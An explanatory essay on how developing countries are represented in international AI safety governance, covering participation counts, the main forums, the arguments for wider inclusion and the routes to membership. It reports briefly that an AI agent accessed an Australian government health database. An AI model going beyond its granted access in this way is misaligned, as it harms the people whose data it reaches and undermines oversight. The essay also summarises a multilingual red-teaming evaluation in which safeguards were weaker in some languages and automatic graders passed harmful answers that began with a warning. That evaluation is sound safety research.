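# Developing countries in global AI safety governance: representation, capacity and the keeping of pledges

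## Who makes the rules for AI safety, and who has been absent

AI safety governance is the set of rules, tests, institutions and agreements meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Almost all of it is less than ten years old. A fairly small group of mostly rich governments created the early parts in their own forums, and the companies that build the most capable models created much of the rest. Developing countries, where most people live, had little part in this work. Governments, the United Nations and AI companies have promised several times to change that.

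The usual figures for the imbalance come from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of a UN advisory body on AI. The UN chose the body's 39 members from 33 countries, and they served in a personal capacity. They checked which of the UN's 193 member states had joined each of seven prominent international AI initiatives. Seven states had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none.

### What the count measured

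The seven initiatives were:

- the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20, a group of large economies (2019)
- the group that drafted an AI convention for the Council of Europe, the European human rights organisation (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, which links AI research and policy (2022)
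- a statement by ministers of the G7, the group of seven rich democracies (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI summit (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial statement, from the second AI summit (2024)

All seven involve governments and are outside the UN. They also span more than one region, because the advisory body excluded purely regional efforts. It counted a state only if the state's own government had endorsed the text, so membership of the European Union or the African Union was not enough.

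Between the two extremes, participation was thin. Of the 75 states that had joined anything, 44 had joined only one or two initiatives. The 118 absentees also cluster heavily by region:

| UN regional group | Member states | In none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
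| African | 54 | 48 |

The finding that seven states endorsed all seven initiatives is weaker than it sounds. One of the initiatives is a statement by G7 ministers, so only the G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) could have endorsed all seven. The finding that 118 states endorsed none does not have this problem, since a state needed only one endorsement to leave that group.

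The figure of 118 countries depends on what the advisory body left out. Its sample excludes UN texts, such as the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, and the two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024, one of which passed unanimously. If the sample included these texts, the gap would look much smaller. The count therefore shows which countries were missing from the selective forums, but it doesn't show that 118 countries had taken no part in any international work on AI. It is also only loosely about safety, because the two summit texts concern the safety of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), while the OECD and G20 principles cover AI in general.

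The figure of 118 countries is also out of date. The members of the advisory body warned that their analysis was "likely to be outdated within months". In February 2026, 86 countries signed the statement of the New Delhi summit, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. Even if all 75 states that had joined an initiative by 2024 were among them, at least eleven of the signatories must have come from the 118 (assuming that all 86 are UN members). As late as January 2026, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) still wrote in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that 118 countries "remain excluded". The figure is better treated as a snapshot from mid-2024.

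A second count is more directly about safety but covers far fewer countries. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), a project of Yi Zeng and colleagues in Beijing, scored 40 countries. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) reports the index's finding that six of the 40 had signed all five key international declarations and initiatives on AI safety. The six are France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

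"Signed" and "declarations" are slightly loose terms, because the five items in the index are the Bletchley and Seoul texts, two documents on military AI from 2023 and 2024, and attendance at the first meeting of a network of government testing bodies. The choice of countries matters more. South Africa is the only African state among the 40, and none of the 40 is on the UN's list of least developed countries, the poorest and most vulnerable states. The index therefore shows uneven participation among countries that already have some weight in AI, but gives no information about the states most likely to be absent.

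### Which countries count as developing

"Developing countries" most usefully means the states that the World Bank classifies as low- or middle-income, based on national income per person. The UN keeps an official list of a subset of these, the least developed countries. Two other terms are common in this field, but neither refers to the same set of states.

There is no official list of "Global South" countries. Writers mostly use the term for Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and the poorer parts of Asia and the Pacific. It also has a political sense, referring to countries that share a history of being outside the centres of power. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, define the newer term "Global Majority" as countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and where communities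 "have been racialized into ethnic minority groupings". This definition is based on region and history, and only indirectly on income. Moldova, a middle-income state in Europe, is therefore a developing country by income but not part of the Global Majority.

China is the hardest country to classify, and any average for developing countries that includes it will mostly reflect China's own figures. The World Bank still classed it as upper-middle-income in 2025, so on income it is a developing country. Yet American and Chinese companies together operate more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, according to figures Camelli and de Mooij cite from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. Okolo and Raji treat China as an exception and say that Chinese and American companies set de facto standards for everyone else.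 *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, recounts that China signed at Bletchley, did not sign at Seoul and signed again at the next summit, in Paris.

India is a lower-middle-income country and belongs in all three categories. But it hosted the New Delhi summit and has at least five AI computing hubs, while more than 150 countries have none. Its presence in a forum is therefore poor evidence that countries such as Malawi are represented there too.

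Singapore presents the opposite problem. The income test excludes it because it is richer per head than most of the G7, but it belongs to the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing states at the UN, and many writers would place it in the Global South. The six countries with full marks in the 2025 index include a "Southern" one only if the reader counts Singapore as Southern.

### What the rules cover and how firmly they bind

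In the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), researchers from China and elsewhere sort the risks of frontier AI into five areas: crime and other misuse; damage to the reliability of information; failures in critical systems; slow effects on society, such as those on work and education; and catastrophes, including loss of control over highly autonomous systems. They judge that the first three have already caused considerable harm, and that what could trigger the catastrophes is still poorly understood.

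Governance covers what governments and companies do about such risks. It includes laws and regulators, tests for dangerous capabilities before a model's release, outside checks on whether developers kept their commitments, incident reporting systems, and channels for warning other countries when something goes wrong.

The field's boundaries are less settled. The World Internet Conference's researchers exclude military AI, while two of the five items in the 2025 index cover only military AI. Many developing countries also have different priorities. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing states, declared in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that for the Global South AI is "first and foremost a development issue". Some of the states missing from the safety forums would probably have brought a different agenda,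 with skills, computing power and access near the top.

The instruments differ a great deal in force, and much confusion comes from running them together.

Under international law, a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law was the first binding international treaty on AI, and such treaties are still unusual. In 2024 the UN advisory body listed 27 UN-related instruments that might apply to AI but were not written for it, 23 of which were binding. It also listed 29 documents specifically about AI, none of which were binding.

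A declaration is a political statement. A government that signs one and then ignores it breaks no law, though it may damage its reputation. The summit texts are all of this kind. Most General Assembly resolutions don't legally bind states either, but the Assembly can use them to set up new UN bodies, and it has done so for AI.

A technical standard is a detailed specification, usually from a specialist organisation such as the International Organization for Standardization. The Global Network Initiative's *MAP AI Literature Review* explains that standards turn abstract principles into requirements that a company can implement and an auditor can check. The UN body counted 58 AI standards from the main organisations in 2022 and 117 by mid-2024, and noted that the field still had no agreed definitions of "fairness", "safety" or "transparency". A standard is voluntary until a law or a customer's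 contract requires it, and it can then bind firms in countries that did not help write it.

A voluntary commitment is a promise a company or government makes about its own conduct. The best-known example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen AI developers signed at the Seoul summit. "Pledge" is the general word for such promises, whether they stand alone or form part of a declaration.

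*Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) describes international responses to AI so far as "overwhelmingly non-binding". Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN advisory body, adds that a small number of private companies decide what frontier AI to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. A government can therefore belong to every forum and still have no say in those decisions.

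### The forums in order of appearance

- The OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019, and the G20 endorsed them the same year. The G7 followed in 2023 with the Hiroshima AI Process, its own set of common principles for developers of advanced AI.
- The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union signed the declaration. Later summits met in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026.
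- The Evaluation Network brings together government bodies that test advanced AI. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and since late 2025 its name has been the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.
- The UN Panel, in full the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 expert members who assess evidence and make no rules. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, and it released a preliminary report in July 2026.
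- The UN Dialogue, or Global Dialogue on AI Governance, comes from the same resolution and is open to every member state. It first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, and it meets next in New York in May 2027.

Also in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese proposal.

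Part of the problem is that the smaller forums acted first. In the seven years between the OECD principles and the first meeting of the UN Dialogue, they settled much of the vocabulary and built the first testing bodies. The advisory body wrote that selectivity is "understandable at an early stage of governance", while governments are still experimenting, but becomes harder to defend as the arrangements mature.

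### Two gaps

By late 2026, any state that wanted to take part in international meetings on AI governance could attend at least one. Two separate gaps affect how much that attendance is worth.

A seat in a forum does not guarantee influence. The UN Dialogue is the most open of the forums, but by design it does not negotiate anything, and the General Assembly gave it no new money from the regular UN budget. Camelli and de Mooij think it could give smaller states a chance to shape norms, but could also entrench the existing distribution of power. They expect that these states may end up bargaining with technology companies as well as with other governments.

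The other gap is between pledges and results. Adding signatories does not close it, because 86 governments can fail to keep a promise as easily as seven can. The UN advisory body treated this as a separate problem from poor representation, and wrote of the difficulty of turning commitments, "however representative, into tangible outcomes". The Seoul commitments were an early example. The sixteen companies had until the Paris summit to publish their plans for handling severe risks. By then, six had fully met their commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to a civil society tracker cited in the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

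## Why representation matters: the arguments and the objections

Wider participation takes money and diplomats' time, so its purpose matters. There are four common arguments for it. One is about fairness, and it holds even if wider membership does not improve the rules. The other three are predictions that wider participation would reveal more harms, get the rules applied in more places, or help poorer countries adopt AI. These arguments rest on different premises, so an objection can refute one without refuting the others.

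Governments made most of these arguments at the UN in September 2026. According to a count by Khalilur Rahman, the President of the General Assembly, 128 of the 194 speakers in the annual General Debate raised AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. More delegations discussed AI than climate change or human rights, according to Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026). But the rise is weak evidence of new influence. The earlier figure is from September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, and the count includes rich states. It also doesn't separate speakers who wanted strict rules from those who wanted cheap access or no rules.

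On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). The Democratic Republic of Congo and Pakistan, both temporary Council members, objected to a few countries and companies making the decisions. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the Congolese foreign minister, said that developing countries could not be reduced to "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026).

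Ishaq Dar, Pakistan's foreign minister, warned that "pacing" frontier AI, or slowing its development, should not become a new form of gatekeeping (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026). He was responding to calls for pacing, some of which came from the industry itself. He argued that if a few countries or companies set the pace and hold others back through restrictions, a safety agenda could become a way to exclude them from the technology.

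### People affected by a decision should have a say in it

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, has argued that because AI will affect every state, it needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape" (Jahangir and Hendrix 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). The World Bank classes Barbados as high-income, but it is a small island state with little influence over AI. Political theorists call the underlying idea the all-affected principle. Applied to AI, the argument has three premises: decisions about frontier AI affect people in developing countries, being affected gives people a claim to a say, and a seat for their government is a reasonable way to honour that claim.

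The premise about effects is well supported. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an AI agent built by OpenAI had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia had no part in OpenAI's decisions about that agent. Australia is rich and sits in most of the forums, but a poorer country would be exposed in the same way and would probably have fewer people to notice the intrusion. Somalia and Sierra Leone similarly argued at an earlier Security Council debate, in September 2025, that the uneven spread of AI leaves vulnerable countries at risk, according to the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington.

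Being affected by a decision may not be enough to entitle people to a say in it. When the American central bank raises interest rates, it affects borrowers in Ghana, but few people think Ghana should therefore get a vote on the rate. Narrower versions of the principle give a say only to people whom a rule binds, or who could suffer serious harm. "A say" could also mean anything from consultation to a veto. The argument supports consulting every country about risks that could reach all of them, but it doesn't necessarily support giving every country an equal vote on, for example, how a laboratory tests a model before release.

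Some governments base their claim to representation on the minerals they supply. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, the Congolese prime minister, linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals such as cobalt, and South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, tied Africa's role in writing the rules to its mineral resources. This argument is partly about fairness and partly a reminder of bargaining power, and countries without such minerals cannot use it.

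### People who live with a system know of harms its makers miss

Developers mostly build and test their models in a few rich countries and a few languages, so people elsewhere may encounter failures that those tests don't reveal. This argument for representation assumes that model safety varies with language and culture, that local people notice failures developers have missed, and that official participation is a good way to get their knowledge to developers.

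Some of the most direct evidence comes from the Evaluation Network, whose only member from a developing country is Kenya. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test run jointly by government bodies from eight countries and the European Union, and led by Singapore's institute. The test covered ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

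The testers started with 699 English prompts in five categories: privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. They produced more than 6,000 translated prompts, although some languages got only part of the set. They put the prompts to two models that anyone can download and run, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Human annotators judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning it was relevant and didn't help anyone do harm. A third AI model graded the same answers so the testers could compare automatic grading with human judgement.

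The testers anonymised the two models in their results. On average, annotators accepted 85.1 percent of one model's answers and 73.7 percent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but every language came within about 10 to 15 percent of the English result. Safeguards were weakest against deliberate attempts to get round them, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a single category, so a user's protection depended heavily on the choice of model. Invented or meaningless text was more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili.

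These results don't consistently favor the languages of rich countries. On privacy, English did worse than other languages, scoring about 8 percent below the best of them for one model and about 14 percent below for the other. Japanese and Mandarin scored lower than English overall, even though both have plenty of digital text.

The results for automatic grading may matter more in practice, because human annotators are expensive and a cheap automatic grader would make it much easier to test hundreds of languages. In six of the ten languages the grader disagreed with the humans on more than 5 percent of answers:

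| Language | Disagreement between automatic grader and humans |
|---|---|
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

Most often, the grader passed an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one example, a user asked about running a DNA test on another person's hair. The automatic grader accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human annotator rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to encourage the test. Vij and colleagues conclude that automatic grading is a useful baseline but still needs human oversight, which supports the case for involving speakers of each language, at least as annotators.

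The numbers deserve only moderate weight because they come from a single run per language, most languages had few annotators, and the main aim was to develop a common testing method. They are also old, since the Network had already reported on the exercise in February 2025 in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). Both models date from 2024 and are far behind the frontier models of late 2026, so the gap between languages may now be smaller or larger.

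Another problem is that the testers translated existing prompts, so they could check whether safeguards against known harms work in other languages but were unlikely to discover a harm that the original authors hadn't thought of. A Singapore exercise in November and December 2024 comes closer to testing the claim about local knowledge. More than 350 people from nine countries looked for stereotypes in the answers of four models, in English and in regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving methodologies for LLM evaluations across global languages evaluation report*.

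It is also unclear how much of this work requires a country's government. The joint test covered Telugu, an Indian language, and Farsi, the main language of Iran, though neither India nor Iran took part. Canada's institute handled Cantonese. Since the testers found speakers anyway, language skills alone seem a poor reason to make a government a member.

The Cantonese work also showed the limits of this approach. The Canadian team translated the prompts for a Hong Kong audience but judged the answers from the position of Hong Kong immigrants living under Canadian law. As a result, some prompts meant to test misuse were no longer valid. People can speak a language fluently without knowing what is illegal, dangerous or insulting where most of its speakers live.

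There is good evidence that safety varies by language and that people notice failures that automatic graders miss. There is much less evidence that seats for governments are the best way to use this knowledge. Annotators, universities and civil society groups could supply much of that knowledge, and a developer can ignore the findings no matter who supplies them.

### Safety rules fail if the states left out do not apply them

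Chesterman thinks this may be the best argument. He compares AI with climate change and pandemics, where countries need one another to act, and with terrorism and cybercrime, where offenders can move or hide their location. A company that dislikes one country's rules can also look for a more permissive country.

How much representation matters depends on the rule. A requirement that a laboratory in California test its models before release can work whether or not Chad has agreed to it. But a criminal can download an open model and run it almost anywhere, so enforcing a ban on using AI for fraud or weapons requires local police and courts to have the laws, the skills and a reason to cooperate.

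Speakers at the Security Council meeting made both kinds of proposal. Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs the UN Panel, said that individual countries could not contain the risks of frontier AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Nearly universal participation would make such a ban much stronger. Amodei also proposed systems for evaluating frontier models, which depend mainly on the countries where the developers are based.

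The argument also assumes that states apply rules more readily when they helped to write them. This is plausible, but the record on AI offers little support for it. The clearest refusal in September came from the United States, which has been in nearly every important forum from the start. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a new global governance structure (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). The day before, President Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

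Giving a country a seat in negotiations doesn't guarantee its cooperation, and the consent of most developing countries isn't yet essential for rules about frontier development. Their consent would matter much more if developers moved their data centres to avoid regulation, or if dangerous capabilities became cheap enough to build in many places.

### Safety work helps poorer countries adopt AI with confidence

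Many governments see safety as a brake on development. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, argue that it is a condition of lasting adoption. People and investors use technologies that they trust, safety measures create trust, and so a country that invests in safety should adopt AI faster and with fewer expensive failures. They offer three precedents:

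- M-PESA, a Kenyan mobile money service, had institutional backing and strong security, which reassured users and helped it to spread widely.
- The Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines cost more than $2 billion and never operated. Wiaterek and colleagues use it as an example of what can happen when planners ignore local risks.
- A ransomware attack on Costa Rica in 2022 hit more than 20 government agencies and cost the economy about 2.4 percent of annual GDP.

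None of the three cases involves adopting AI. M-PESA also met an obvious need in a country where many people had no bank account, so it is hard to say how much of its success came from security. Costa Rica is the most useful comparison because it shows how expensive insecure digital systems can be, and attackers now have AI to help them.

Wiaterek and colleagues also say that public trust in AI is already high across the Global Majority. If so, distrust is probably not holding adoption back. Dunya News reports that the World Bank lists the obstacles as electricity, connectivity and skills. A better version of the argument is that people who already trust AI may rely on systems that don't deserve that trust, and safety work would help them tell which ones do.

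That is mainly a reason for a country to be able to test systems for itself. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued at the General Debate that every region should be able to check the systems it uses without depending on a few private companies. A seat in a forum helps indirectly, by giving a country access to shared methods. The Evaluation Network published its first guidance for outside testers in July 2026. The guidance covers how to choose a benchmark, keep results comparable and record what was done, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute. Countries outside the Network can use the guidance, but they cannot help decide which problems the next guidance will cover.

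### Rule-taking: how foreign rules arrive without a vote

Wagner also told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards and norms that they had little part in creating. Receiving rules in this way is usually called rule-taking, and it can happen to a country that hasn't signed anything.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the main example. Under Article 2, the Act applies to any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also applies to companies outside the EU when people use the output of their AI systems in the EU.

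Suppose a firm in Nairobi uses AI to rank job applicants for an employer in Germany. The firm has no office in Europe, but the Act covers it because its rankings affect a decision there. The Act also classes recruitment as a high-risk use. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, the firm will have to deal with requirements, such as record-keeping and human oversight, on which Kenyan voters and officials had no vote.

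Commercial decisions can spread the rules further. A developer that changes a product to satisfy European law may find it cheaper to sell the same version everywhere. A user in Dhaka then gets European safeguards even though Bangladesh has passed no such law. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. Its strength varies by product, because a company can instead make a separate version for Europe or stay out of the European market. Governments also sometimes copy foreign laws, since copying takes much less work than drafting from scratch.

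The AI Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves much of the detail to technical standards, which European standards organisations write. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. The Nairobi firm could try to prove compliance in another way, but following the standard would usually be simpler and safer. The firm would then keep its records according to a standard that Kenyan engineers did not write.

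A small country that takes its AI rules from Europe gets the results of years of legislative work without having to do it, and its exporters can follow one set of rules instead of many. But the EU AI Act is meant to protect people in Europe, and a European company that sells a prohibited AI system only to buyers elsewhere can fall outside the ban. A developing country may therefore bear some of the costs of European rules and get only part of the protection.

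American export controls affect other countries more directly. The United States has used controls on advanced chips to limit who can get the computing power for frontier AI, as Chesterman describes. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended controls to the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of certain advanced models. The next administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it, but kept controls on chips. Other countries had no vote on either decision. This is close to what Dar meant by gatekeeping, although the controls are mostly about national security and competition with China.

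A seat at an AI summit or the UN Dialogue would not have changed any of these rules, because the European Parliament, EU governments and officials in Washington made them elsewhere. Having to follow rules made by others is a good reason for developing countries to want influence, but a weaker reason to seek it in forums that produce only declarations.

### The case for small groups

People who prefer small forums point out that a few governments, mainly those of the United States and China, have direct authority over the laboratories that build frontier AI. These governments can inspect a laboratory, demand tests or delay a release. Including another 180 governments in negotiations about such measures would create many opportunities for delay while bringing in hardly any more laboratories. Frontier models change within months, while UN negotiations often take years.

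The talks on autonomous weapons are a discouraging precedent. The subject reached the agenda of a UN weapons convention in 2014, and a group of government experts has met every year since 2017. Chesterman calls the progress "halting, at best", with long arguments over basic definitions. Smaller efforts have moved faster. Around the time of the September meetings, the United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Finland and Norway launched a call for pre-release testing and independent evaluation, which 22 leaders initially supported. Matthijs Maas, whose book on AI governance Chesterman reviews, accepts that "smaller, informal, and like-minded groups" may have to settle some norms first.

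The weapons talks are weaker evidence for small forums than they look, however. Chesterman observes that states more able to deploy such weapons were generally less willing to accept even non-binding commitments. The resistance came largely from powerful states, many of which would also belong to a small group of leading AI powers. A small forum is faster only if its members want to act, and in September the United States did not want new global structures of any size.

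Small groups can also lose the trust of the countries outside them. РАПСИ's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026) reports Russia's argument that a group of Western states predominates in the Security Council and might use it to impose a self-interested approach at the expense of more inclusive forums. Russia could veto any such resolution, so there is reason to doubt its stated concern for inclusion. But Dar also asked for open forums with universal participation under the UN, and Pakistan has no veto.

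An agreement can start with a small group and gain wide membership later. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which Chesterman calls arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history, began with a few dozen states in 1987 and eventually included every UN member. It gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and a fund later helped pay their costs. Human rights law, by contrast, began with very wide participation and added stronger obligations afterwards. For AI, a small group seems better suited to work on testing methods and emergency contacts between the main developers' governments, while bans on misuse need more countries from the start.

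### Would a wider forum neglect severe risks?

A related worry is that a universal forum would spend its time on computing power, training and investment, and give little attention to dangers such as loss of control over advanced AI. Some evidence supports this. When India hosted an AI summit, it emphasised impact and the distribution of benefits. The Africa Declaration on AI, from a 2025 summit in Kigali, concentrated on development and gave comparatively little attention to systemic risk, as Wiaterek and colleagues note.

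But rich countries had begun to shift their focus away from safety before either meeting, and keeping developing countries out would not have prevented that. The Paris summit of February 2025 replaced "safety" with "action" in its title, and Chesterman writes that many attendees described it as more like a trade show. Britain and the United States also renamed their AI safety institutes.

The objection also treats developing countries as a bloc, which they are not. Jahangir and Hendrix collected statements from governments outside the Western AI powers and China, and the positions were far apart:

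| Country | Position at the General Debate, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Türkiye | Negotiate a UN convention on AI |
| Bangladesh | Provide technology transfer, skills and affordable access |
| Nigeria | Do not let "paranoia" decide the country's technological future |
| India | Respect each nation's right to shape its own AI ecosystem |
| Argentina | Do not regulate pre-emptively; limit companies' liability for AI agents |

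It is uncertain whether a wider forum would do less about severe risks, partly because the smaller forums have set a low standard. Nigeria and Argentina would probably resist a strong focus on these risks, but Türkiye wants binding law. Pakistan said it took the calls to slow frontier AI seriously, which put it closer to many safety researchers than to the White House.

### Governments, their people and their officials

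Seats go to governments, which may not speak for their people. Rulers who use AI to watch their critics have good reason to oppose limits on surveillance. In his closing speech to the General Debate, Rahman raised the exclusion of women and girls from education, employment and public life. A government that excludes half its population in this way can hardly claim to represent their experience of AI at an international meeting.

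This weakens the arguments about fairness and local knowledge the most, since both are about people. It weakens the argument about applying the rules much less, because even an unelected government controls the police and courts needed to enforce a ban on misuse. The problem also extends beyond developing countries. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI platform Hugging Face addressed the Security Council, though no voter had chosen any of them. Forums can reduce the problem by admitting civil society groups and independent researchers alongside governments. This doesn't solve it, because a repressive government can often decide which of its citizens can travel and speak.

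For the poorest states, taking part also uses up scarce staff time. A ministry may have only a handful of people who understand digital policy, and the same people may be responsible for mobile networks, data protection and online fraud. Sending one of them to Geneva or New York for a week takes them away from that work. Rahman also noted that only a fraction of the UN's development goals are on track. A government short of nurses and electricity can sensibly skip a meeting on frontier AI.

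The usual reply is that the rules will come anyway, and that they are harder to change later than to influence early. This is true of some rules, such as a standard that will affect a country's exporters, but much less true of a non-binding declaration. France's institute for AI evaluation has published advice, summarised by AISI, that testers with limited time and staff should first work out which decision a piece of work will inform and what result would change the next step. A small ministry could choose which meetings to attend in the same way.

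## How a country gets a seat and what the seat allows

Each forum on AI governance has its own way of admitting countries. Some hosts send invitations, some founders choose their partners, and the UN admits all its members. What a country can do once it is inside also varies, so it helps to separate four stages of participation:

- Being present: the country has someone in the room.
- Speaking: it can put its position on the record.
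- Drafting: its people write or amend the text.
- Deciding: its vote or consent affects the result.

A country does not have to go through these stages in order. For example, a government can decide whether to sign a declaration it did not help draft, and an expert can help draft a report that no government will vote on.

### Invitation: the AI summits

The host government chooses the guests at an AI summit. Of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, only Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were African. At the Seoul summit six months later, the leaders of ten countries and the EU issued their own declaration, and none of the ten was a developing country. Developing countries joined the ministers' session the next day. Later hosts invited many more governments, but an invitation to one summit gives no right to attend the next. Switzerland will hold the 2027 summit in Geneva, according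 to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

The host usually also prepares the declaration and collects comments on it. A guest can ask for changes and refuse to sign if it doesn't get them, as the United States and Britain did in Paris. Their refusal made news and weakened the text. A refusal by Rwanda would probably have had little effect beyond the missing signature.

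The G7 offers a similar kind of seat. At the June 2026 summit in Évian, France involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the discussions (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). It also invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies to a working lunch with the leaders. The G7 leaders alone produced the summit's nine declarations, so Kenya's president had roughly the same formal standing as the head of an AI company.

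### Founding membership: the Evaluation Network

The Evaluation Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most had agreed at the Seoul leaders' session to link their testing bodies. Kenya, still the only African member, joined in time for the first meeting.

Two members have published accounts of the Network's work, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Neither explains how another country could join. Having a testing institute is evidently not enough, since India has one but was not a member, even though the Network arranged to meet at the New Delhi summit.

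A member can achieve more in the Network than at a summit, because the Network is small and its work is technical. Members met with researchers and companies in San Diego in December 2025 and agreed on eight points about how to run an evaluation, including that testers should consider different languages and cultures. That point clearly matters to Kenya, though it also matters to Japan and Singapore. The members did not decide what testers should prioritize when money and staff are short, which is probably the question that matters most to a poorer country.

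The Network's guidance is not binding. A country that wants to join may need good relations with Washington as well as a laboratory. NIST, the American standards agency, writes that the US testing centre takes part partly to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

### Nomination: the International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley commissioned a regular summary of the science on risks from general-purpose AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Thirty governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN each named one person to its advisory panel. The thirty countries were almost the same as those that had signed at Bletchley, and the African members were again Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Governments that Britain did not invite in 2023 therefore tended not to get a seat on this panel either.

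Nominees comment on drafts, while Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. A country therefore has a limited part in drafting and no vote. The seat is still useful because a nominee can point out evidence from their region that the writers have missed, which doesn't require a large delegation.

### Accession: the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's 46 member states negotiated its AI convention with eleven other states: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. No African state took part. The negotiating states could sign as soon as the convention opened in September 2024. Any other state has to wait until the convention is in force and then needs an invitation from the Council's Committee of Ministers. The Committee must first get the unanimous consent of the treaty's parties, so any one party can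 keep a new state out.

By July 2025 no Global Majority state had signed the convention. Uruguay has signed since, but it helped to write the text and the World Bank classes it as high-income, so its signature is weak evidence of how open the convention is to poorer states. Georgia and Moldova signed on the first day. Both are middle-income countries, so they count as developing by income, though not as part of the Global Majority.

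Ratifying the treaty gives a state more than any declaration would, because it brings a seat in the conference of the parties, which follows how the treaty is applied and can consider amendments. It also imposes legal duties, so a government without the staff to carry them out has a good reason to delay ratifying.

### Fees and committee work: technical standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, write AI standards in a joint committee, SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies. Participating members vote on drafts and are expected to contribute to the work, while observing members receive the documents and can comment. A draft becomes an international standard if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it.

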